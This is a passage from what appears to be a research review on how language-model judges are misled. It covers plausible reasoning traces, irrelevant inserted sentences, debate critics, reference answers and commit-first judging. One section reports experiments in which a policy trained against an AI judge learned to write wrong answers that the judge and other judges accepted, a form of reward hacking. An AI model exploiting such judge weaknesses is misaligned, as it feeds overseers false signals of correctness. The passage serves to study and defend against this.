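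Tu and colleagues suggest that these traces look plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong. In Bayesian terms, that would put the likelihood ratio near 1, meaning the traces carry almost no information about whether the answer is correct. That can't by itself explain the collapse, because judges should ignore uninformative traces. GPT-4o's agreement with the truth on these answers instead fell from 88% without traces to 52% with them. The judges evidently gave the traces far more weight than they gave their own knowledge of the answers. It is unclear why DeepSeek-V3.1's traces had so much more effect than Qwen3-32B's, because the study did not measure how the two models' traces differ in length, tone or quality.

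A larger study suggests that better generators make errors harder to catch, even for judges that reason in writing first. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge each other's solutions without a reference answer. To compare generators fairly, they measured error detection only on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Most judges accepted most right solutions throughout. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted nearly all right solutions, it was about 3 times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one when Llama-3.1-8B wrote them, but only about 1.2 times as likely when Qwen3-32B did. Its approval of a Qwen3-32B solution was then almost no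 evidence that the solution was right.

Zhou and colleagues attributed the change to the kind of error the generators made. Weak generators contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or gave no final answer, while strong generators tended to miss a case early on and then reason consistently. A judge that looks for visible flaws will find the weak generators' errors but miss those of the strong generators.

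More capable judges did better overall in this study, but not on every type of problem. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose almost linearly with its own ability to solve the problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%, and on hard logical reasoning it did not improve with ability. GPT-4o's advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B also shrank when the solutions came from strong generators. All these judges are from 2025 or earlier, and most are not reasoning models, although the reasoning models tested showed the same patterns.

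Advocacy should also have a likelihood ratio near 1, since a model that always defends its answer will defend the wrong ones too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles. In one setup, a strong model gave an answer and then argued for it before a weaker judge. In another, a critic first decided whether the answer was right, then argued its case too. Hearing only the defence made judges more likely to agree with the answer, whether or not it was right. In three of the five model pairings, including one with Gemini 3 Flash as judge and one with Opus 4.5, adding the critic cut the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points while hardly changing how often judges rejected right answers.

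The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. In both, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarize its objections instead of checking them. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two causes from the general ability of the models. Their results do fit the Bayesian argument, because a capable critic, unlike an advocate, writes different things about right and wrong answers.

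### Irrelevant sentences in the trace

To find out what in a trace affects a judge's verdict, Tu and colleagues added four irrelevant statements of common knowledge, such as the length of the Earth's orbit and the boiling point of water, to the start or end of each trace. In other versions, they made some of the statements false. The table gives pass rates on a different sample of Natural Questions, in which 44.8% of the answers were right.

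| Judge | Answer only | Unaltered trace | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | One false statement, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 13.4% |
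| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The paper concludes that judges respond to both the fluency and the factual accuracy of a trace, but its evidence about accuracy is weak. True statements at the start caused nearly all of the drop in the pass rate, and making one of them false lowered it by at most another five points. Further false statements had no consistent effect. For example, GPT-4o's pass rate fell to 7.8% in one version and rose to 23.4% in the next.

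Each added sentence is fluent but out of place, so "fluency" isn't quite the right word for what the additions disturbed, and whether they are only a surface flaw is debatable. They leave the answer and the argument for it unchanged, so by a strict definition they are a surface feature and should not affect the verdict. But a judge isn't told that an experimenter inserted them. A model that interrupts its reasoning about a pop song to state the boiling point of water may well be malfunctioning, and malfunctioning models presumably give more wrong answers, so some loss of confidence is reasonable.

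The size of the loss is much harder to defend. With the statements at the start, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1% of all answers when almost 45% were right, so it rejected at least 97% of the right ones. GPT-4o accepted 18.4%, so it rejected at least 59% of the right ones. No plausible link between digressions and wrong answers would justify rejecting so many. These two judges were among the most selective with natural traces and also overreacted most to the statements, which suggests that their selectiveness is partly a general tendency to reject answers.

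The effect of position is hard to justify too. Statements at the start lowered every judge's pass rate more than the same statements at the end. Tu and colleagues compare this to a person who sees an early error and distrusts everything after it. But no step of the argument depends on the added statements in either position, so a judge that followed the argument would treat both cases alike. The study reports only pass rates here, so we can't tell whether the additions changed how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones. Deciding whether the judges' doubt is fair would require counting how often natural digressions accompany right and wrong answers.

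### Judges that reason before they decide

If judges fail because they read too quickly, letting them reason first should help, and on fixed test sets it does. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with and without a written "thinking" stage. The models chose the better answer in each pair from RewardBench and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives their accuracy without and then with thinking, where guessing would score 50%.

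| Type of question | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 64% → 83% | 86% → 93% | 95% → 96% |
| Difficult chat | 45% → 47% | 47% → 60% | 60% → 79% |
| Safety | 48% → 48% | 72% → 72% | 84% → 88% |
| Reasoning | 52% → 70% | 66% → 87% | 77% → 96% |

The largest model gained most from thinking where the choice was hardest. On reasoning questions, 16.6% of its judgments were right only with thinking, and 1.7% were right only without it. The smallest model stayed at about chance on difficult chat and safety with or without thinking, so a judge seems to need a certain level of ability before thinking helps. For the 4B model, thinking less than doubled the computation and raised accuracy by 10.5 points on average. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead took eight times the computation and raised accuracy by 4.5 points.

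Thinking also made the 4B model harder to mislead. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model make the worse answer in each pair wordier, the judge kept its original choice 74% of the time without thinking and 83% with it. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the figures were 87% and 92%. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also tested such claims, and found reasoning models no more robust than ordinary ones on human preference data, although they did better on factual questions. Jayarao and colleagues switched thinking on and off within a single model, which isolates its effect better than comparing different models. But they tested only small models, and these percentages measure consistency, not accuracy.

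Reasoning also improves the judges of late 2026. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and the small Qwen3.5-4B with and without reasoning, and Claude Opus 5.5 only with it. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to difficult questions, one right and one wrong. In LLMBar, the judge assesses whether an answer follows instructions, and in RewardBench 2 it picks the best of four answers. The last column shows the share of questions for which the judge's top choice among 16 scored answers was correct.

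| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 94.6% |

On JudgeBench, a 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning. GPT-5.6 gained most from reasoning when choosing from 16 answers. These tests all used fixed sets of answers, so they don't show whether a reasoning judge stays reliable when a policy is trained against it.

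Reasoning may help mainly because it lets the judge work out its own answer. Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return probabilities for fixed options without writing anything. They scored between 67% and 85% on JudgeBench. When GPT-5.6 supplied a short reference answer for each question, eleven of the 14 scored between 90% and 93%, about as well as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Commit-first judging is also based on the idea that a judge does better when it has a good answer to compare with.

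### Whether stronger judges remove the problem

On short-answer tasks, the strongest judges of 2026 show much less bias toward answers that only look well reasoned. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 judges, including several generations of OpenAI models. On JudgeBench, GPT-4.1 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.2 88.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both 93.1%. In a separate test, GPT-6 was right on 91.8% of pairs when both answers had the same style and on 90.1% when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. The accuracy of Jev, a decision model, fell from 85.4% to 76.6% under the same change. GPT-6 ran at low reasoning effort, so even a little reasoning seems to protect a capable judge from being misled by elaborate answers.

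Li and colleagues found that Jev did about as well as GPT-6 when the verdict could be found from the text, as when the prompt included the evidence for a claim. When the judges had to work out the verdict themselves, Jev trailed by 14 points in mathematics and 28 in logic puzzles. This fits the claim that capable judges make better use of what they read, and it shows that this ability matters most when a judge has to work out the verdict itself.

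However, several things limit what can be concluded from these high scores. Neither Subramanian nor Li and colleagues compared verdicts with and without the generator's trace, so nobody has repeated the experiment of Tu and colleagues on judges of this strength. Both studies also used mostly pairs, in which one answer is always better. A lenient judge can do well on pairs and still accept most wrong answers when it sees them one at a time. And GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the JudgeBench answers in both studies. When Subramanian gave four of the best decision models JudgeBench pairs written by a Claude model, all four did worse, scoring 74% to 78% instead of 81% to 85%.

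Judges also tend to share the errors that remain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that frontier judges from different companies made correlated errors on RewardBench (average correlation 0.42), so that six of them carried about as much information as two independent judges. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same false statements more often than chance would predict. A wrong answer that convinces one strong judge will therefore often convince another, so a panel of them gives less protection than its size suggests. Bad labels probably explain some of this overlap. Li and colleagues had a person check 26 factual judgments that both Jev and GPT-6 had apparently got wrong, and in 24 of them the evidence did not support the official label.

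Strong judges also still struggle with longer answers when they have no reference or evidence to check against. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 200 general responses, half of which human annotators had marked as containing made-up claims. It agreed with the annotators on 56% of the responses, barely better than guessing, though its average confidence was 96%. The team did not run GPT-6 on this sample, so newer judges might do better.

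## The view that judges err because they do not solve the problem first

The third view is that judges err because they only estimate how plausible the shown answer is. Even without a reference answer, a judge could work out its own answer and compare the two. A wrong answer in plain prose can still seem plausible if its number is about the right size, its steps seem to follow from one another and its method suits the question. If this view is right, removing headings and confident phrasing will do little to help a judge, and the remedy is to make it reach its own answer before the shown one can influence it.

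### Judges misled on problems they could solve

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 misjudged answers to a mathematics problem that it could solve when asked separately. The answers it was grading had misled it, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 showed a similar weakness. Asking GPT-4 to reason in writing first was not enough, because in many cases its own working repeated exactly the mistake in the answers. In another method, GPT-4 instead solved the problem in a separate prompt, without seeing the answers, and the judging prompt included its solution as a reference. This cut the judge's failure rate from 70% to 15%.

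That remedy only works if the judge can solve the problem. *LiveBench* (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo competition mathematics and logic puzzles that it struggled to solve, and found that it could not grade answers to them accurately either. So a better procedure can help judges that could solve the problem but don't, while judges that can't solve it need outside help.

### Training a model to convince a judge

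Zhou makes the fullest case that the procedure is at fault. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B was both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and graded them without a reference. Whenever it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two formed a training pair. Zhou then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in a pair. Finally, Zhou checked the model's answers to all 1,319 test questions against the known solutions, which never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward.

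Zhou also deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by turning off its thinking mode and requiring a compact, structured reply. The policy got about 21% of the questions right, while Qwen3 models that could reason at length got 76% to 88% right on similar questions.

This training raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge was the same model, so it changed during training too. To account for this, Zhou had the untrained version grade answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. In a control run that based the reward on the known solutions instead of the judge, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge–truth gap hardly changed, so the inflation came from the judge's reward and not from DPO.

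The new errors also convinced judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the figures before and after one training run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65 → 91 | 31 → 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59 → 83 | 36 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 → 77 | 38 → 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 → 57 | 27 → 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 → 92 | 21 → 5 |
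| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44 → 55 | 31 → 9 |

The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama alone, and it averaged 65% over three training runs. Zhou blames a blind spot that the judges share. However, the panel would have accepted 47% even if the judges' errors had been unrelated (the product of their three false-positive rates), so most of the 55% reflects how lenient each judge was by then. The judges' errors overlapped more before training, when the panel accepted 44% but would have accepted 24% if the errors had been unrelated.

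Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no role in that reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%.

These results are a problem for the view that judges reward the appearance of reasoning. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before, so the policy had not won approval by padding them. They were cleanly structured but had bad arithmetic. Zhou concludes that the errors are a matter of substance, not surface. That goes a little too far, because length is only one surface feature, and a short, tidy calculation can look more careful than a long, muddled one. Separating the effects of surface and substance would require changing how tidy the answers are without changing their arithmetic.

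A repeat of the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge gave the opposite result on length. The pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs, by 16 to 21 points, with no gain in accuracy. In those three runs the outputs also grew longer, and the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. In the other two runs, that share ended at 12% and 23%. The longer outputs may have won approval by looking more thorough, or the length may have been a by-product of something else that won approval. The experiment doesn't show which, so it doesn't rule out the first view.

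### How accuracy limits the gap

The formula for the judge–truth gap also shows how large the gap can get. With *a* as the policy's true accuracy, it is

gap = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × (1 − TPR)

The second term can only lower the gap, and FPR can't exceed 1, so

gap ≤ 1 − *a*

With an accuracy of 0.20 and the Qwen3-4B judge's error rates after training, the formula gives 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72. The measured average over three runs was 0.735.

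A pass rate can't exceed 1, so it can't exceed the accuracy *a* measured at the same time by more than 1 − *a*. Zhou calls this limit falsifiable, but that applies only to the practical version, which uses the accuracy from before training and could fail if training made the policy less accurate. How close training brought the gap to its limit is more informative.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
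|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, normal reasoning | 84% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The gap nearly reached its limit in the first two settings, but got only about halfway there with normal reasoning. On TruthfulQA, the judge was slightly too strict. A developer who trains on problems that the policy mostly solves therefore risks little from this kind of reward hacking. The risk is greatest on problems that the policy mostly fails, which are also where it has the most to learn.

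### Committing to an answer first

Suppose the judge writes its own answer without any influence from the one it has to grade, and accepts only if the two match exactly. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, which can't happen more often than it makes mistakes of any kind:

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could not see the policy's answers, so an independent Qwen3-4B judge should accept at most 7% of the policy's wrong answers. Zhou calls this limit the independence bound. The judge would normally accept fewer, because two wrong answers to the same arithmetic problem often differ.

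The bound can also be used to test whether the shown answer influenced the judge. In one attempted remedy, Qwen3-4B was prompted to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if it was unsure. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, ten times the ceiling, so its verdicts can't have come from independent solutions. Zhou describes such a judge as anchored to the shown answer. The model may have skipped solving the problem. If it did solve and compare as instructed, its solution must have drawn at least 1.2 bits of information from the shown answer, more than the outcome of a coin toss provides.

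In commit-first judging, the judge can see the answer it is grading but must write "My answer:" and a result before comparing the two. This cut the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, and 97% of the judge's own answers were right. The sample contained only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one mistaken acceptance, but a larger test gave a similar result. On the full test set, Zhou hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, both before and after the policy's training. Commit-first judging also worked for Llama-3.1-8B, raising its discrimination from 8 points to 91.

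The stricter procedure also prevented the inflation when used as a training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's accuracy, however, stayed essentially flat. Requiring an exact match would also reject the empty openers that fool some judges, since they contain no result to match.

Zhou credits the whole improvement to independence, but the judge's room to reason may explain part of it. The ordinary judge's prompt already said to solve the problem independently, but the judge had to return a score and then an explanation within 256 tokens, so it had little chance to work through the problem before scoring. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved the problems first had its reasoning mode on and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Tests on fixed sets of answers have found that reasoning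 before the verdict also improves judges that can see the answer the whole time. The missing control is a judge with the same room to reason that can see the answer from the start. GPT-4's copied mistakes in 2023 suggest that such a judge would still go wrong sometimes, but current reasoning models might copy much less.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

The independence bound is weak when the judge is a poor solver. If a judge solves 20% of the problems, the bound allows it to accept up to 80% of the wrong answers. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge had an advantage over the policy. Both were the same model, but the policy had to answer without reasoning and got about 20% right, while the judge could solve 93%. On a problem that is hard for every available model, the judge has no such advantage. If the judge and the policy are the same model, they are also more likely to make the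 same mistake.

Zhou's second experiment tested weaker judges on programming. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge chose the one it rated highest, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. When Qwen3-1.7B itself was the judge, the gap between its approval of the chosen programs and their true success rate grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with sixteen. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The next table shows the gap with sixteen programs when judges had to sketch their own solution first.

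| Judge | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 0.23 |

Committing to a solution first made the 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. It helped the 8B judge, but a gap of 0.23 remained, and the gap was no smaller at 14B. Two correct programs can look quite different, so the judge can't check the shown program by exact match with its own and again has to form an opinion about it. Essays, plans and most advice also have no result to match. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a rubric or a runnable test in such cases, but has not tried it.

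The gap also depended on the wording of the prompt. On the same programs, Llama-3.1-8B's gap was −0.11 with a strict instruction and +0.72 with a lenient one. The model barely distinguished working programs from broken ones with either instruction, so the wording mostly affected how readily it accepted answers.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) independently tested whether judges grade more accurately when they can answer the question themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. They reasoned in writing, and the majority of five attempts decided each verdict. The table shows each judge's agreement with the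 experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, separately for the questions it had answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Question answered correctly: no reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's answer | Question answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
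| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The pattern fits the independence argument well. The judge's own answer helped all five judges on questions they had answered correctly and none of them on those they had got wrong. The questions they got wrong were presumably harder, but responses to them were still gradable, since the expert's answer brought agreement to between 0.56 and 0.92.

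The effect sizes give less support to the idea that anchoring is the main fault. On questions the judges could answer, solving first raised kappa by 0.04 to 0.22. For four of the five judges, kappa differed by 0.40 or more between questions they could answer and questions they could not. These judges already had room to reason when they had no reference, which may be why solving first helped them much less than it helped Zhou's judge. The comparison with Zhou's judge is loose, because the answers these judges graded had not been trained to fool them. When the judges graded single answers instead of pairs, their own answers helped only three of the five on questions they could solve.

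A model's own answers are also risky to use as references. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplies as references for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. Judges were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, especially when they had no reference or used one they had written.

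### What a correct reference adds

A judge that can't solve a problem can use a reference instead, and the effect is large even for one of the strongest judges of late 2026. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, and computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. The judges graded these answers with the answer key, with documents the answering system had retrieved, or with neither.

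| Judge | What it saw besides question and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 11.1% | 69.3% | 58 |
| | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 66.8% | 58 |
| | Answer key | 0.1% | 97.7% | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 45.7% | 58.9% | 13 |
| | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 59.1% | 29 |
| | Answer key | 10.3% | 83.4% | 73 |
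| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 58.0% | 77.6% | 20 |
| | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 55.5% | 30 |
| | Answer key | 17.0% | 92.7% | 76 |

Telling Claude to solve these questions first would probably not have helped much, because answering them often means combining hundreds of records. The retrieved documents did not help either, since eight passages can't establish a median over a whole literature. Without the key, Claude accepted 23.0% of all answers, close to the 20.4% that were correct, but only because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out.

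Judges accepted wrong answers from some systems far more often than from others. One of the six systems could query the database, and Claude accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers when it didn't have the answer key. That fell to 26.0% when Claude saw the queries and their results, and to 0.8% when it saw the key. The smaller judges had more trouble with a system that answered from memory. That system was right only 4.2% of the time, yet Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of its wrong answers and ranked it the best of the six.

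Judges are also too generous without a reference in other tasks. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to credit wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human annotations generally supported the changes. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that the scores of 12 judges clustered near the top of the scale, and suggests that most responses seem strong when judged in isolation.

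A reference helps less when a question has many acceptable answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a reference helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, a judge given only a correct reference summary did about as poorly as it did without one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faulty and on sound outputs, was 0.552 with the summary and 0.565 without, where guessing would score 0.5. Giving the judge the original article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference summary erased 82% of that gain. A good summary can leave out or reword what the reference includes, and a judge that compares the two may take the difference for a mistake.

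### When the reference is wrong

A slightly wrong reference answer can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with experts was 0.46 without a reference and 0.50 with one taken from another question. It fell to 0.21 when the reference was an expert's answer with an error edited in, because the judges then rejected correct answers. Agreement was 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had confirmed, nearly as high as the 0.69 with an expert's own answer, so a model can draft the reference if a person checks it.

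*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models marked answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. Their marks moved closer to those of human markers when they were given official solutions, and further away when they were given false ones. The judges still ranked the answers in much the same order, so they still responded to quality to some extent.

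Lee and colleagues found the opposite fault, in which judges such as GPT-4o overrule a reference that contradicts their own answer. The plausibility of the reference probably explains much of the difference. Their judges mostly accepted a believable false reference but often overruled an absurd one, such as one that named someone who never played football in answer to a question about goalkeepers. On science questions with absurd references, GPT-4o lost 49 points of accuracy with the standard prompt and 66 when it reasoned in writing first, apparently because the reasoning made it rely more on its own answer. With believable references, reasoning reduced the loss from 22 points to 18. Solving the problem first can therefore protect a judge from a wrong answer, but it can also lead the judge to ignore the answer key.

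### Grading a solution by what it helps to solve

A research-level problem may have no reference solution, and the judge may be unable to produce one. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to score solutions without a reference, which they call Consequence-Based Utility. A correct solution should contain a method that also works on similar problems. They give a model the hard problem, one proposed solution and a related question whose answer is known, and have it try the related question many times. The proposed solution's score is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over all the related questions.

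In one example, the problem asks for a number that describes an algebraic structure called D8, and the related question asks for the corresponding number for a structure called E7. The right answer for D8 is 11,504, but one wrong solution confuses two kinds of object and gets 170. A model that follows this solution will probably repeat the confusion on E7 and get a wrong answer, which can be caught by checking it against the known one.

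Mathematicians wrote 70 problems and 122 variants for the test. More than half of the original problems were too hard for every model the team tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each problem came with one expert solution and nine model solutions, four right and five wrong. The table compares the new method with ordinary judging by the same model, each with 64 attempts per solution. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a right solution scores higher than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

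| Model | Top-scoring solution is right: judge → new method | AUC: judge → new method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% → 76.3% | 71.4% → 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% → 74.6% | 69.0% → 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% → 75.8% | 65.8% → 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% → 73.4% | 69.5% → 71.4% |

On average, ordinary judges scored right solutions higher than wrong ones, even on problems that the same model almost never solved. So a judge can get some indication of whether a solution is right without solving the problem. But the gap in scores shrank sharply as the problems got harder, and the new method distinguished right from wrong solutions much better on the hardest ones.

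Son and colleagues also found signs that presentation affects the judges' scores. As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B gave above-average scores to 44% of the experts' correct solutions, which are often terse, while the new method did so for 57%. The team also examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge had scored above average and the new method below. Of these, 71% left out steps that a reader would need to check the solution, and 31% cited a named result in place of an argument. These percentages cover only cases where the two methods disagreed, so they don't show how often judges give high scores to polished but incomplete solutions in general. They do suggest that the judges gave high scores despite missing steps when the overall argument read well.

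The method needs related questions of suitable difficulty, because the model will solve very easy ones and fail very hard ones whichever solution it has seen. On a set of easier contest problems, ordinary judging picked a correct solution 93.5% of the time and the new method 85.6%. Good related questions are also expensive. The mathematicians received about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. Son and colleagues tried generating the related questions automatically for two sets of graduate-level problems, and the share of GPT-OSS-20B's top choices marked correct rose from 43% to 79% on one set and from 45% to 72% on the other. But models also supplied the reference answers for those sets and graded the solutions, so these gains partly measure agreement among models.

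## What research on people predicts about persuasive explanations

An AI judge learns from text that people wrote, and its developers usually train it further on people's choices between answers. If people overrate explanations that read well, judges may too. Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge explanations. Some of their experiments isolate the effect of presentation better than most tests of AI judges do, because they add irrelevant material to an explanation without changing its logic. The results lead to specific predictions about judges, though several famous effects shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments.

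### Ease, effort and empty reasons

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person reads and understands a text. It depends partly on the print, but in *Metacognitive Experiences as Information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) also list features of the message, such as its complexity, coherence and fit with its context. Alter and Oppenheimer (2009) argue in *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation* that these different kinds of ease affect judgment in much the same way. Readers can mistake ease for truth because the two often go together. People probably hear a true statement more often than any one false alternative, and a statement they have heard before is easier to process. Readers go wrong when the ease has some other source and they don't notice.

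Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in strong colours and some in fainter ones. The students judged the easier-to-read statements true more often. The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. A meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found an effect of 0.49 for repeating a statement. The readability effect may not be real, because *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. A related claim, that people rely on how easily examples come to mind, has weaker support. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias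 can explain all 200 significant results in its favour.

The effect of repetition on belief is much better established. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repetition made people more likely to believe even statements that contradicted what they knew. People can learn to treat ease of processing as a sign of falsehood, but Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found this harder when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour.

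Familiar wording might affect a judge that reads plain text, although colour would not. The list by Schwarz and colleagues includes how often ideas occur together in ordinary language, and a language model learns this kind of regularity when it learns to predict text. A wrong answer that uses a standard method and stock phrases could therefore have something like fluency for a judge, though the judge might not take that as a sign of truth.

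People also judge a work by the effort they think went into it. Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004), in *The Effort Heuristic*, gave readers the same poem but told some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. Those told 18 hours rated the poem higher and thought it worth more money. In a similar experiment with two paintings, the effect was as strong among self-described art experts as among novices. With pictures of medieval armour, the effect was stronger when the picture was blurred, so people seem to rely on effort most when they have little other information about quality.

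Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one by Ziano and colleagues (2023) that confirmed the result for the paintings but not clearly for the poem. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, showed that the inference depends on whether people are thinking that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. The effect reversed for everyday drawings in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, where undergraduates gave lower creativity ratings to drawings that supposedly took more effort. A long reasoning trace also suggests effort, but we can't predict from these findings whether a judge would treat it as a sign of diligence or of struggle.

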